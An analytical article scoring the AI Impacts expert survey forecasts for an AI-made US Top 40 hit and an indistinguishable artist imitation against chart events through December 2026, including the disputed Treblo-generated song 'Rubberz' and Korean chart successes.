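# Expert forecasts of AI-made hit songs and artist imitations, scored against events

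## What the survey asked and what would count as success

The Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI) is a recurring survey in which machine-learning researchers estimate when AI will be able to do particular tasks, from folding laundry to proving theorems. Two of the tasks are composing a song good enough for the US Top 40 and producing a song that listeners cannot tell from a new one by a named artist such as Taylor Swift. AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, ran the survey with academic collaborators in 2016, 2022 and 2023, each time contacting researchers who had recently published at leading machine-learning venues. In 2016, 352 of them replied, a response rate of 21%, according to *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017). *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) reports 738 respondents in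 2022 and 2,778 in 2023, at response rates of 17% and 15%. Katja Grace, who leads the survey, wrote in AI Impacts' *FAQ* of October 2025 that results from a fourth wave, run in 2024, were coming soon.

The survey's forecast that draws the most attention is for "high-level machine intelligence", the point at which "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". In 2016 the respondents' pooled answer gave that an even chance within 45 years, and nobody can score such a forecast until much of that time has passed. The survey also asked about short-term tasks, including some involving pop songs, because those forecasts can be checked sooner. Grace and colleagues argued in 2017 that the many milestones expected within a decade would supply "ground-truth evidence about the reliability of individual experts".

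That inference is weakly supported. In *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 "Expert Survey on Progress in AI"*, Levermore (2023) scored the 2016 milestone forecasts against events and found no evidence either way on whether people who forecast well over a few years also forecast well over decades. The survey's organisers also say that the respondents are experts in AI research, not in forecasting. Pop charts are further from their field than most of the milestones are. Still, the music forecasts can be checked against a rich public record, unlike some of the others.

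### The wording

Each respondent got four randomly chosen tasks, from a list of 32 in 2016 and 39 in 2023, so far fewer people answered the music questions than took the surveys. In the 2016 survey, 38 people answered the question about the hit song and 41 answered the one about the imitation. By 2023, each task received around 250 estimates. The wording of the two music tasks stayed the same across the surveys.

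The first task is "Compose a song that is good enough to reach the US Top 40", and the system "should output the complete song as an audio file". The second task is "Produce a song that is indistinguishable from a new song by a particular artist", for example "a song that experienced listeners can't distinguish from a new song by Taylor Swift".

The survey asked respondents when each task would be *feasible*, not when it would happen. AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) reproduces the definition respondents saw, under which a task is feasible once at least one of "the best resourced labs" could get it done "in less than a year" if it wanted to. The instructions told respondents to ignore whether any lab would want to. Half of them gave the number of years until the task had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible, and the other half gave its chances of being feasible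 within 10, 20 and 50 years. This difference in format affected the answers.

### "Good enough to reach the US Top 40"

"Good enough to reach" seems to set a standard for the song's quality, which a song could meet without charting. Thousands of human songs are presumably good enough to chart but never do, because no label promoted them or they came out in the wrong week. The survey uses the same construction for a novel "good enough to make it" to the *New York Times* best-seller list and for poker played "well enough to win the World Series of Poker". The poker task is about skill and doesn't require the tournament to admit a program.

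Chart success depends only partly on quality. In the release week of her album *Midnights*, in October 2022, Taylor Swift held all ten of the top places on the Hot 100, Billboard's main US song chart, but hers were probably not the ten best songs in America that week. Judging whether a song is "good enough" therefore requires an unstated assumption about whose name is on it and how much money is spent promoting it. The most natural assumption is a capable but not famous act with ordinary label support. That is a judgement, and someone who assumes otherwise will date the milestone differently.

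The audio file requirement is stricter than it looks today. In September 2016, a few months after the first survey, Sony's computer science laboratory in Paris released "Daddy's Car", a song in the style of the Beatles. Software composed the tune and harmony, but a French musician, Benoît Carré, wrote the words and arranged and produced the track. Even if the song had been a hit, it would not have met the milestone, because the software's output still needed people to turn it into a recording. The system must produce the finished recording itself, which for a Top 40 song nearly always includes sung vocals.

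"US Top 40" usually means places 1 to 40 of the Billboard Hot 100, which combines streams, radio play and sales. It can also mean Billboard's separate 40-place chart of what stations with the "top 40" radio format play. AI songs in particular could place differently on the two charts, because radio programmers might refuse to play a song that has enough streams to enter the upper Hot 100. The Hot 100 is the better measure because it comes closer to reflecting what the public listens to. A high place on one of Billboard's many genre or download charts does not count under either meaning, though a headline about an AI song "topping the Billboard chart" may refer to one of those.

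### "Indistinguishable from a new song"

An imitation could satisfy the survey's wording without being good, because it could pass for one of the forgettable tracks on an artist's albums. A hit, meanwhile, need not sound like any existing artist. AI Impacts combined the two tasks in 2016 when it wondered what would follow if machines could "write pop hits that sound like Taylor Swift as well as Taylor Swift can". That is a third, harder task, and no respondent gave a date for it. AI Impacts' *Automation of music production* (2017) also blurred the distinction by summarising both sets of answers as a forecast about "top quality music".

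The song must be *new*, so a cover or a reworked old recording does not count, and a fan cannot tell whether it is genuine just by knowing the artist's catalogue. It must pass for the work of a *particular* artist, but the wording does not specify how many artists the system must be able to imitate, so success with one easily copied singer would technically be enough. The listeners must be *experienced*, but the task does not specify in what. A producer with thirty years in studios and a fan who knows every Swift bridge by heart would listen for different things. The survey's organisers were also inconsistent on this point, since the short label for the task in Grace and colleagues' paper uses "expert listeners", which sounds more demanding than the question that respondents answered.

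The survey does not include a test protocol. The obvious experiment would be to play listeners a mixture of real and imitated songs, all unfamiliar, and ask which is which. Guessing would give 50% correct, and the imitation would pass if listeners did no better. The test becomes harder to pass as the number of judgements grows. With 100 independent judgements, the margin of error is about ten percentage points either way, so listeners could get 59 right and the result would still be compatible with guessing. With 10,000, the margin shrinks to one point, and a score of 52% would show that people can hear some difference. The experiment would also be hard to run, because it needs real songs by the artist that experienced listeners have never heard, and only the artist has those.

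### How much human help is allowed

Neither song task specifies how much a person may contribute. In the same questionnaire, the definition of high-level machine intelligence includes the word "unaided", and the theorem-proving task requires a system to work "Routinely and autonomously". All seven tasks that the organisers added in 2023, such as building a payment website or finding and patching a security flaw, explicitly rule out further human input. The song tasks date from 2016, so the omission is probably an oversight rather than a deliberate decision to allow human help.

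Some human part is plainly acceptable, because somebody has to ask for the song. Beyond that the cases differ.

Human-written lyrics are the most awkward case. Lyrics are half of a pop song, so it is hard to say that a system setting someone else's text to music can "compose a song", even if it creates the melody, singing and production itself. Such a song is strong evidence about the musical half of the task, but the ability to write lyrics would have to be shown separately. Lyrics are unlikely to be the bottleneck, given how well language models write verse to order.

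Light editing, such as trimming an intro, matters little. But if a producer replaces the vocal, rebuilds the drums and mixes the song again, the file people heard is no longer the one the system produced, and the song does not meet the audio-file requirement.

Choosing the best of many attempts is a different kind of help, because the system still produces each song in full. Suppose only one generated song in a thousand is good enough to chart. Someone who makes 3,000 has about a 95% chance of getting at least one, since the chance that all of them fail is 0.999^3,000, or about 5%. A person with a good ear then has to find it, which is a real contribution. But selection still seems compatible with the wording of the song task, which doesn't include "routinely" as the theorem task does. Human songwriters also throw away most of what they write.

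If a star releases an AI-made song under her own name, her fans may get it into the Top 40 whatever it sounds like. In that case, its chart position is evidence about her audience rather than the song.

### Song generators and voice clones

Two quite different technologies produce what people call AI music, and only one of them attempts the tasks in the survey.

A song generator, such as Suno or Udio, turns a text prompt into a finished recording with vocals. The user describes a style and either supplies lyrics or lets a language model write them. The main difficulty is the length of the audio. A CD-quality recording has 44,100 samples a second, so a three-minute song has nearly eight million numbers per stereo channel, far too many to generate one by one and still put the chorus in a sensible place. Engineers therefore first train a codec, a pair of neural networks in which one compresses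 the sound into a code and the other rebuilds the sound from it. With plausible values of 50 time steps a second and four code numbers per step, the same song takes 36,000 numbers.

The generator works on this compressed version. One kind of generator predicts the codes in order, much as a language model predicts text. Given the prompt, the lyrics and the music so far, it assigns a probability to each possible next code, draws one, and repeats. The other kind, a diffusion model, starts from random noise and removes a little of it at each of many steps, using the prompt to guide each step towards the requested music. Both kinds learn from a large library of recordings which words and sounds tend to go together. The codec then turns the finished code back into sound. The voice, instruments and mix are generated together, without a written score or a human singer. Because both methods involve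 chance, the same prompt gives a different song each time.

To make a voice clone, somebody sings a guide vocal, or a synthetic singer provides one, and software reproduces the same words and melody in another singer's timbre, the quality that makes two voices on the same note sound different. The software first reduces the guide vocal to a description of which speech sounds occur when, and at what pitch, discarding as much as possible of what identifies the singer. A neural network then generates a voice from that description. It was trained only on recordings of the target singer, which it had to reconstruct from descriptions of the same kind. Because those descriptions held little of the singer's identity, the network had to learn to supply it, so it produces the target's voice even when the description comes from someone else's singing. A person then mixes the new vocal over a backing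 track.

A voice clone gets the tune, the words, the timing and most of the phrasing from elsewhere. It does not meet the first wording on its own, because it composes nothing and outputs a vocal track, not a complete song. The imitation task is slightly less clear-cut, because it uses the looser verb "produce" and has no sentence about audio files. But a new Taylor Swift song involves more than her timbre. If a human writer imitates her lyrics, a human singer copies her delivery and the software changes only the timbre, then listeners who cannot tell the difference have been fooled mostly by the humans' work. "Heart on My Sleeve", the 2023 track with cloned voices of Drake and The Weeknd, raises this difficulty. A clone can still be one component of success if a song generator does the rest.

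### Two ways to keep score

On the *event reading*, a milestone is met only when it has publicly happened, meaning that an AI-made song has entered the top 40 of the Hot 100, or that experienced listeners have demonstrably failed to tell an AI-made song from a named artist's new work. On the *capability reading*, it is met once a leading lab could have done it within a year, which is how the survey defines "feasible".

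Levermore used a version of the event reading and judged that neither song task had been met by February 2023. He counted only what had become public, and he gave each forecast an extra twelve months to allow for the "less than a year" in the definition, since a lab may have nothing to show until a year after a task becomes feasible. So in February 2023, six and a half years after the survey, he scored the forecasts for five and a half years. He acknowledged that a count of public events tends to run late, because a task may be feasible before anyone has done it. The method also assumes that whatever has happened was feasible, which for songs holds only if what happened was the task itself. A chart entry that owed its success to a human producer and a star's following does not show that the task was feasible.

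The capability reading matches the question, and a fair score for the experts must ultimately use it. But nobody can observe what a lab could have done, and it is easy to claim that a lab could have done almost any task if it had tried. Such a claim needs visible evidence, such as blind listening tests, products already on sale, or near misses on the charts by companies much smaller than the best-resourced labs. A public event then shows that the task was feasible by that date at the latest.

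The readings differ most for the artist imitation. A hit song earns money, so someone will probably try to make one as soon as it looks possible. No large company has released a convincing fake Taylor Swift song, but that is weak evidence that none could, because releasing one would invite a lawsuit.

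## The forecasts of 2016, 2022 and 2023

According to AI Impacts, the median answers in 2016 gave both songs a 10% chance of being feasible within 5 years, 50% within 10 (by 2026) and 90% within 20. These answers came from the half of the sample who were given probabilities and had to name years (the *fixed-probabilities framing*). The other half, who were given years and had to name probabilities (the *fixed-years framing*), gave rather different answers.

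Grace and colleagues combined the two halves into an aggregate forecast by fitting a probability curve to each person's answers and averaging the curves. The average reached 50% after 11.4 years for the hit and 10.8 years for the imitation. People took the survey in May and June 2016, so the 50% dates are late 2027 for the hit and early 2027 for the imitation.

Fewer figures have been published for the later surveys. The blogger Scott Alexander listed the 2022 medians in *Through a Glass Darkly* (2023), an essay for the magazine *Asterisk*. For 2023, the preprint by Grace and colleagues gave the imitation at least an even chance by 2028. The journal version plots the date for the hit but doesn't print it. The chart is in date order, and the hit comes two places after fine-tuning a large language model, which respondents expected by 2028, so the hit's date is probably 2028 or 2029.

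| Survey | Kind of figure | Song | Answers | 10% | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Median, fixed probabilities | Hit | about half of 38 | 2021 | 2026 | 2036 |
| 2016 | Median, fixed probabilities | Imitation | about half of 41 | 2021 | 2026 | 2036 |
| 2016 | Aggregate forecast | Hit | 38 | – | late 2027 | – |
| 2016 | Aggregate forecast | Imitation | 41 | – | early 2027 | – |
| 2022 | Median, from Alexander | Hit | a subset of 738 | – | 2029 | – |
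| 2022 | Median, from Alexander | Imitation | a subset of 738 | – | 2027 | – |
| 2023 | Aggregate forecast | Hit | about 250 | – | 2028 or 2029 (read off a chart) | – |
| 2023 | Aggregate forecast | Imitation | about 250 | – | by 2028 | – |

Wherever the two songs have different dates, the imitation comes first. Perhaps respondents thought that a known style is an easier target than popularity.

The table's figures for 2022 and 2023 can't be compared directly, because one year has medians and the other has aggregates. Grace and colleagues instead compared the 50% answers from the fixed-probabilities groups of both years using Yuen's test, which discards the most extreme answers at each end before averaging. The average forecast for the hit was 2.6 years earlier in 2023 than in 2022, with a confidence interval from 1.2 years later to 6.5 years earlier. For the imitation, it was 2.4 years earlier,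 with an interval from 0.5 years later to 5.2 years earlier. Both intervals include zero, so neither shift is statistically clear. Using the same test, they also found a clear shift of about six years for a best-selling novel.

The 2023 survey also covered researchers from six publication venues instead of two, but this hardly affected the song forecasts. Researchers who had published only in the four new venues differed from the rest by less than half a year on the hit song and by about a month on the artist imitation.

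*Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) reported that respondents to a separate survey in late 2019 appeared more optimistic than those of 2016 about AI composing a Top 40 hit. They gave even odds that AI would write a best-selling novel by 2034. However, AI Impacts cautioned in its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) that Zhang and colleagues had reworded many of the questions, so much of their data is not directly comparable with the other surveys.

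### From three answers to a curve

A forecaster who answers "5, 10 and 20 years" has given three points on a curve of probability against time. Scoring that forecast at another date, such as five and a half years, requires the rest of the curve. The organisers used the gamma distribution, a family of curves for waiting times with two adjustable numbers, shape and scale.

A shape of 4 and a scale of 2.7 years come close to the three answers. This particular curve describes the wait for four breakthroughs in a row, if each arrives at random after 2.7 years on average. The probability that all four have arrived by year *t* is

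P(t) = 1 − e^(−x) × (1 + x + x²/2 + x³/6), where x = t/2.7.

The probability is about 15% at 5.5 years, where x is about 2.04. It rises to about a third by 8 years and 54% by December 2026, ten and a half years after the survey.

The fitted curve gives 12%, 51% and 94% at the dates for which the respondent said 10%, 50% and 90%. A curve with two adjustable numbers cannot generally match three points exactly, so the organisers chose the one with the smallest sum of squared errors in probability. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, reanalysed the 2023 answers and found that this method sometimes matches two of the points and almost ignores the third. In one case, a respondent gave an event a 90% chance of happening within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave it 99.98%.

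When Adamczewski eliminated such misfits by using curves that pass through all three points, the aggregates for human-level AI barely changed. The choice of curve also makes little difference for the answer "5, 10 and 20 years". A lognormal curve that passes through all three points gives 13% at 5.5 years and 34% at 8 years, close to the gamma curve's figures.

The method of combining the curves matters more. The organisers average everyone's probabilities at each date, so a few sceptics can pull the result well below the typical view. If two people give a song a 55% chance by 2026 and a third gives it 5%, the median is 55% but the average is 38%. Something similar probably happened with the imitation. At ten years, the median was 50% in one format and 60% in the other, but the aggregate did not reach 50% until 10.8 years. Adamczewski found that using the median instead of the average considerably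 changes the forecasts for human-level AI, but he has very little confidence that the median is better.

### Two formats, two answers

For the hit song, the fixed-years group's median answers were 27.5% within 10 years, 50% within 20 and 90% within 50. This random half of the sample therefore put even odds at 2036 and a 90% chance at 2066, while the other half's dates were 2026 and 2036. The two question formats cover different points on what should be the same probability curve, so a respondent with a settled view would give consistent answers to both.

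Only about 20 people answered about each song in each format, so chance could explain part of the gap. It probably doesn't explain all of it, because the fixed-years framing produced later forecasts on most questions in 2016, 2022 and 2023. In 2023, Grace and colleagues found that the fixed-years group gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence within 34 years, while the other group gave the same chance within 17.

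The imitation task only partly follows this pattern. The fixed-years group gave it a 60% chance within 10 years, compared with the other group's 50%, but a 75% chance within 20 years, compared with 90%. The fixed-years group also gave it a 99% chance within 50 years. Levermore compared the two formats on ten of the tasks at the ten-year mark. The fixed-years answers were later on five tasks, the same on three and earlier on two, including the imitation.

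Nobody knows which question format gives better forecasts, so the organisers average the results. On the AI Impacts blog, Katja Grace (2017) wrote that the large differences between formats suggest the respondents' guesses are "not super reliable", though better than nothing. The experts' forecast of a hit for 2026 was either 50% or about 25%, depending on how the organisers asked the question.

### Scoring a probability

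The usual way to score such forecasts is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster's overall score is the average over many questions.

A forecast of 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens. The fixed-years group gave the hit a 27.5% chance of being feasible within ten years, which scores about 0.53 if it was (0.725 squared) and about 0.08 if it wasn't (0.275 squared). They gave the imitation a 60% chance, which scores 0.16 if it was feasible by then and 0.36 if it wasn't.

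Because the gap is squared, forecasters get their lowest, and therefore best, expected score by stating the probability they believe. Someone who believes an event has a 30% chance can expect a score of 0.21 from saying 30%, 0.25 from saying 50% and 0.30 from saying 0%. But this holds only on average. One song that arrives early or late is little evidence of whether 27.5% was a sensible number, so a fair assessment needs many forecasts.

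### Two scorings from 2023

When Levermore scored the 2016 survey in February 2023, he used only the medians from the fixed-probabilities framing and did not fit curves. For each task he took the highest of the three probabilities whose date had passed, or 10% if none had. Both song tasks had a 10% chance at 5 years and a 50% chance at 10, so at his cut-off of 5.5 years he treated them as 10% forecasts. He counted neither as achieved, so each forecast scored a near-perfect 0.01.

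The experts' average score across the 32 tasks was 0.21. Levermore judged that ten tasks had been achieved, while the experts' answers implied about nine. He also calculated that the experts would have scored 0.26 or 0.27 (he gives both figures) if they had expected every task to take 1.5 times as long, and 0.29 if they had expected every task to take two-thirds as long. He concluded that the experts were "in general pretty accurate".

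That seems a little generous, because a forecaster who gave every task a 31% chance, the share Levermore judged achieved, would also have scored 0.21. Nobody could have known that share in 2016, but the comparison makes 0.21 look like weak evidence of skill. But his rounding worsened the experts' score, as he points out. Six tasks that he treated as 10% forecasts did happen, and they account for about 70% of the total penalty. Some of them would have scored better on a fitted curve.

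He also cautions that his verdicts were somewhat subjective and that the sample was small, with only seven forecasts at the 50% level and one at 90%. If he had judged that both song predictions came true, each would have scored 0.81 instead of 0.01, and the overall average would have risen from 0.21 to 0.26, slightly worse than saying 50% to everything.

In June 2023, Alexander used a simpler method, comparing the year by which the median respondent gave each task a 50% chance of being done with the year when, as best he could tell, AI first did it. He too counted both song tasks as not yet done, but they weren't due until 2026. Of the 2016 forecasts he could grade as early or late, six were too early and six too late. Only one task, beating the best humans at the video game Angry Birds, had not been done by the date when the experts were 90% sure it would be. He called this accuracy "mind-boggling".

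Alexander was much harsher about the 2022 answers. By his count, AI had already achieved nine tasks earlier than the median forecast and none later. Respondents had given eight of the nine less than a 10% chance of happening so soon. Some had happened before the survey began. The program Pluribus had beaten top professionals at poker in 2019, but respondents in 2022 didn't expect a machine good enough to win the World Series of Poker until 2027. ChatGPT came out a few months after the survey closed and, according to the judges he relied on, achieved five more of the tasks. The median forecasts for those five had ranged from four to ten years.

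The count of nine tasks early and none late is a weaker criticism than it sounds, because the earliest median date in the 2022 survey was 2024 and no task could have been late by June 2023. The criticism based on the 10% chances still holds. If the respondents' probabilities had been right, only about three of the 32 tasks should ever have arrived so early, and Alexander had already counted eight.

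Alexander suggested that respondents may have picked a number of years that sounded right for a hard but not impossible problem, rather than forecasting a date, and picked much the same number whenever somebody asked. If so, the forecast dates should have slipped by six years between 2016 and 2022. People with stable views and no new information would have kept the same dates. The median slip was three years over all the tasks and also three years for the hit, from 2026 to 2029. The imitation slipped by only one year, from 2026 to 2027. The hit therefore slipped half as far as the theory predicts, and the imitation a sixth as far.

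The 2016 answers fit the theory better. The median response was "5, 10 and 20 years" for six of the 32 tasks, including the two songs, a robot outrunning the fastest humans over five kilometres, and a program working out the physical laws of a virtual world. Respondents who thought separately about pop music, running robots and physics are unlikely to have arrived at the same three round numbers. Many had probably never considered when a machine might write a hit, and 2026 may have been little more than a default for them.

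## Has AI made a song good enough for the US Top 40?

As of early December 2026, nobody has identified an AI-generated song in the top 40 of the Hot 100. The closest was "Rubberz", a synth-pop single by the Los Angeles rapper Fenix Flexin, which peaked at No. 58 in summer 2026. On the event reading, the milestone remains unmet half a year after the date by which the median respondent in 2016 gave it a 50% chance. The capability reading is harder to judge because it depends on how good the charting songs were and how much of each one the software made.

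### What a chart place measures

Billboard compiles the Hot 100 from weekly US streams, radio play and sales, using data collected by the company Luminate. A paying subscriber's stream counts for more than one with adverts. Plays of TikTok clips don't count, though a popular clip often leads people to play the song on services that are counted. Even the lowest places take a lot of listening. According to Radio X's *Hot 100 First Timers* (2023), the rapper 310babii entered at No. 100 with 5.2 million streams in a week and a radio audience of 2.5 million.

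Billboard's download charts are much easier to top, because few Americans still buy songs. In November 2025 "Walk My Walk", by an AI act called Breaking Rust, led the Country Digital Song Sales chart with about 3,000 downloads. For years, Billboard's album chart counted one download as equal to 125 paid streams. At that rate, 3,000 downloads equal 375,000 streams, about 7% of the number that put 310babii at No. 100. One person could have bought all 3,000 for under $4,000. Nothing suggests that anyone did, but because it would cost so little, topping the chart is weak evidence that the public likes a song.

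### The entries of 2024 and 2025

The first AI-generated song on a major national chart was probably "Verknallt in einen Talahon", which entered the German singles chart at No. 48 in August 2024. Josua Waghubinger, who released it as Butterbro, wrote the words and used Udio to generate the music and singing. The song parodies 1960s German pop, and its lyrics play on stereotypes about young immigrants, so much of its appeal came from a joke that a person wrote. It still reached a general chart about four months after Udio opened to the public.

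Telisha Jones, a poet from Mississippi, releases songs as Xania Monet. She writes the lyrics, and Suno generates the music and vocals. In September 2025 "How Was I Supposed to Know?" topped Billboard's R&B Digital Song Sales, which has the same weakness as the country download chart. A few weeks later it entered Adult R&B Airplay at No. 30, which is better evidence because radio programmers had to pick it over songs by human singers. But that chart covers a small part of US radio, and the song never reached the Hot 100.

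Breaking Rust's only chart success was on the download chart. The credits for its song "Walk My Walk" list one writer, Aubierre Rivaldo Taylor, and little is public about which generator made the recording or how much a person changed it.

### The "Puerto Rico Song"

In April 2026 Bill Stiteler of Pittsburgh, who performs as Saxboy Billy, posted an AI-generated song about Puerto Rico on TikTok. Good Morning America's *Meet the man behind the viral AI-generated 'Puerto Rico' song* (2026) reported that people had used it in more than 46,000 posts by late May. The singers Charlie Puth and Luke Combs had also joined the trend by then. MediaPost's *From Viral Hit To Official Anthem* (2026) reported that the song had hundreds of millions of plays across all platforms by July, when the island's tourism organisation adopted it. The lyrics follow Stiteler's own first visit, so he presumably supplied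 at least their content.

Songfacts' *The Puerto Rico Song* lists a chart peak of 81, well short of a top 40, but doesn't name the chart. The song had an enormous audience, but mostly as a few seconds of background in other people's videos rather than as a record people chose to play through.

### "Rubberz"

Fenix Flexin, a Los Angeles rapper and founding member of the rap group Shoreline Mafia, released "Rubberz", produced by Purps on the Beat, on June 5, 2026. He sings on it in what sounds like a British accent, over 1980s synthesisers. Some listeners suspected AI as soon as he shared snippets before the release. He and Purps denied it, and Fenix Flexin said he had improvised the song in the studio. He also tried to put on the accent in interviews and live performances, according to Defector's *Fenix Flexin Puts Bankrolls On The Table And AI On The Charts*.

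At the end of July another producer, Medasin, argued in a detailed video that the whole song came from Treblo, a song generator that had been called Sonauto until two days before the release. Stereogum's *Fenix Flexin's "Rubberz" Seemingly Confirmed As AI-Generated By Treblo Exec* (2026) reports that Medasin easily reproduced the vocal style with Treblo, that the software kept reusing lyrical motifs found in "Rubberz", and that one of the preview clips had "Sonauto" in its filename. The first two points could be coincidence or good mimicry, but the filename is hard to dismiss.

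Fenix Flexin replied by posting the song's stems, the separate vocal, drum and other tracks that a producer would have if he had built the song himself. Medasin then showed how easily software can split a finished recording into stems, and Fenix Flexin deleted his video.

On August 3 Treblo released a classifier that estimates whether a recording came from its own generator. Stereogum uploaded "Rubberz" and got the result "Very likely Treblo". The company says the tool wrongly flags fewer than one in 10,000 songs that Treblo didn't make. Even if the song seemed to have only a 10% chance of coming from Treblo beforehand, being flagged would raise that chance to about 99.9%, assuming the tool catches 90% of Treblo's songs. Among 100,000 songs with those odds, the tool would correctly flag 9,000 and wrongly flag at most nine.

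That figure depends on the company's own error rate, and the company stood to gain from being credited with a hit. The result also doesn't show how much a person added afterwards. But it is consistent with the filename, and Treblo's co-founder Ryan Tremblay said the same day that "someone appears to have used our model".

A few days later the rapper backed down. *So, Uh, One of the Songs of the Summer* (Catlin, 2026) quotes him saying that he had never denied using AI and had said only that it had "nun to do with the recording process". He added that he hadn't known what the app was until the mixing stage, which suggests that somebody else had operated it. According to Medasin, he layered his own voice over Treblo's output to make the song look real. If so, people contributed a second layer of vocals and some mixing, and the software made most of what listeners heard.

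The rapper's publicist, Audible Treats, gave the song's peak as No. 63 in late June. By August 4 it had reached No. 58. The chart available that day covered listening up to July 30, around the time Medasin published his case, so the listeners who took the song to No. 58 had heard rumours of AI but seen hardly any of the proof. The song seems to have climbed no further, since a profile of Treblo on a Chinese news site, 凤凰网's *杀入Billboard，单曲播放量3500万次，4人团队小众App正凭“免费无限”改写AI音乐？* (2026), still gave No. 58 on November 30.

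Many songs that used AI for one step have charted higher. The Beatles' "Now and Then" reached No. 7 in November 2023 using software that extracted John Lennon's voice from an old demo, but people composed and played it. A fully generated song could have entered the top 40 without anyone noticing. Outsiders took two months to establish where "Rubberz" came from, even though it had sounded suspicious from the start. A less peculiar song might have gone undetected, so the event reading includes only songs known to be AI-generated.

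### A No. 1 in South Korea

"The Adult I Dreamed Of", a rock ballad by an act called Meomuru, went higher than any of these, though in another country. It came out in June 2026 and spread as background music for short videos. On November 13 it reached No. 1 on the Top 100 of Melon, South Korea's largest music streaming service, and it was still there a week later, according to The Korea Times' *AI-generated song's chart success draws mixed reactions* (2026). The music critic Park Hee-a took its success to mean that the public can no longer tell AI-generated music from human music. The success doesn't show this, because Meomuru had disclosed the AI vocals in the album description and listeners may not have minded.

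Two professional songwriters, Lee Yong-seok and Choi Seong-hyeok, are behind Meomuru. They use Suno for the vocals and do the planning, songwriting and editing themselves. The milestone requires the system to compose the song, so a No. 1 song with a tune and lyrics written by people doesn't meet it, even if the vocals are AI-generated.

"Forest of the Heart" by Joseon Hiphop was much less successful but fits the forecast's wording more closely. According to The Straits Times' *AI-assisted song climbs South Korean charts* (2026), a person supplied the concept and lyrics, AI composed and sang the song, and it ranked No. 89 on the same chart.

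Success abroad is still useful evidence of quality. Korean listeners could choose professionally made pop, yet for a week they played a song with a synthetic voice more than any other. Suno can also generate vocals in English, so its voices are presumably good enough for an American hit. The evidence is weaker for the song as a whole, because Korean ballads rarely reach the US Top 40 and Melon counts only plays on its own service, not radio airplay.

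### How much credit the software deserves

"Rubberz" was fronted by an established performer, but his following is unlikely to be large enough to explain its chart position. His first Hot 100 entry, "Heat Stick", with his Shoreline Mafia partner OhGeesy, came in at No. 98 in 2024 on 6.5 million weekly streams, Radio X reported. "Rubberz" went 40 places higher and was still improving on its June peak weeks later, whereas a song that depends on devoted fans usually starts high and drops. He also had a publicist, radio play, a tour to announce and public praise from the rapper Tyler, the Creator. A capable but not famous act with a label could expect roughly that much support, so it is natural to assume it when judging whether a song is "good enough to reach" the Top 40.

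The argument over whether "Rubberz" was AI-made gave the song publicity that an ordinary act would not have had. Some people must have played it only to judge for themselves. We don't know how many did, but the publicity probably raised its chart position.

Selection matters less because the survey's wording allows it. Treblo lets people generate as many songs as they like for free, and developers who connect their own software can pay $330 a month for 6,600 songs, according to 凤凰网. At five cents each, 3,000 attempts cost $150. A performer can also post snippets and let the public help choose. "Rubberz" went viral as a snippet before it came out.

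Human-written lyrics are a more serious problem for most of the cases. People wrote the lyrics for Butterbro, Xania Monet and Meomuru. The recycled motifs that Medasin found suggest that Treblo wrote at least part of "Rubberz", although 凤凰网 counts lyrics among the program's weak points. Lyrics are unlikely to hold a lab back, but no song yet combines clearly AI-written lyrics, AI music and a high place on a general chart.

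### Could a leading lab have done it?

A four-person team in San Francisco built Treblo, with far fewer resources than the labs that the survey asked about. Google, which has had a music model, Lyria, since 2023, could have spent the year that the survey allows training a larger one, paying musicians to rate the results and picking the best of millions of songs. Since four people could build a generator whose output reached No. 58 behind a minor star, such an effort would very likely have reached No. 40. The gap of 18 places is also fairly small. When a star releases an album, a dozen or more of its tracks can enter the Hot 100 at once and push other songs down by as many places.

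The absence of a Top 40 entry despite so many attempts suggests that AI has not yet made a song good enough. In November 2025 the streaming service Deezer was receiving about 50,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, or 18 million a year. News Radio KOTA's *Music industry fends off flood of AI music 'stealing' the charts* (2026) put AI's share of Deezer's daily "downloads", presumably meaning uploads, at about 44% by August 2026. Human musicians upload a broadly similar number of songs and get several hundred of them onto the Hot 100 every year. Only one AI song has entered the Hot 100, and Stereogum called it "genuinely terrible". A sceptic can reasonably say that "Rubberz" was a novelty hit, with a rapper's fake accent as the joke, and that no generated song has yet drawn a Top 40 audience for its own sake.

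However, most of those uploads had no promotion, and human songs without promotion almost never chart either. AI songs also face obstacles unrelated to their quality. The major labels sued Suno and Udio in June 2024 and had little reason to promote songs made with them. Sweden's official chart excluded a largely AI-generated folk song in January 2026 even though it was leading Spotify's Swedish chart, and Billboard kept the dance track "I Run" off its charts in 2025 during a dispute over the song's vocal. As far as anyone knows, the richest AI labs haven't tried to make a hit. The lack of a Top 40 entry is therefore only weak evidence that AI can't make a song good enough for one.

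Critical approval can't be the test of "good enough" either, since critics dislike much of any week's Top 40. The Meomuru case partly reduces the worry about novelty, at least for the voice, because its listeners, many in their 30s and 40s, liked a sincere ballad about adult life falling short of what they had imagined as children.

### Dates and scores

If the milestone requires an AI-made song to have entered the Top 40, it had not been met by December 5, 2026. A first entry during 2027 looks more likely than not, because "Rubberz" came close and many people are now trying.

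On the capability reading, the most likely date is 2025, within a range from mid-2024 to mid-2026. A much earlier date is implausible because OpenAI's Jukebox, the best generator of sung music in 2020, took about nine hours to produce one minute of rough sound, and convincing full songs arrived only with Suno's third version and Udio in spring 2024. The definition allows a lab almost a year, so one that started then would have had until spring 2025 to improve on them. The late end of the range comes from "Rubberz", which existed by June 2026. If that song was good enough, the task was probably feasible by mid-2025. There is perhaps a 15% chance that it wasn't good enough and that even the best labs still can't reach the milestone.

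Scoring the forecasts requires a probability for December 2026, but the later surveys have published only the date at which the probability of a hit reached 50%. The table below therefore takes the curve that fits the common 2016 answer of 5, 10 and 20 years and, for most forecasts, stretches or squeezes it to match the 50% date. The fixed-years group's figure instead comes from a straight line between its answers for 10 and 20 years. The true averaged curves are probably flatter, which would raise the lowest percentages a little.

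| Forecast | Date for 50% | Implied chance by December 2026 | Brier score, capability reading (met) | Brier score, event reading (not met) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 median, fixed probabilities | 2026 | 54% | 0.21 | 0.29 |
| 2016 median, fixed years | 2036 | 29% | 0.50 | 0.08 |
| 2016 aggregate | late 2027 | 44% | 0.31 | 0.19 |
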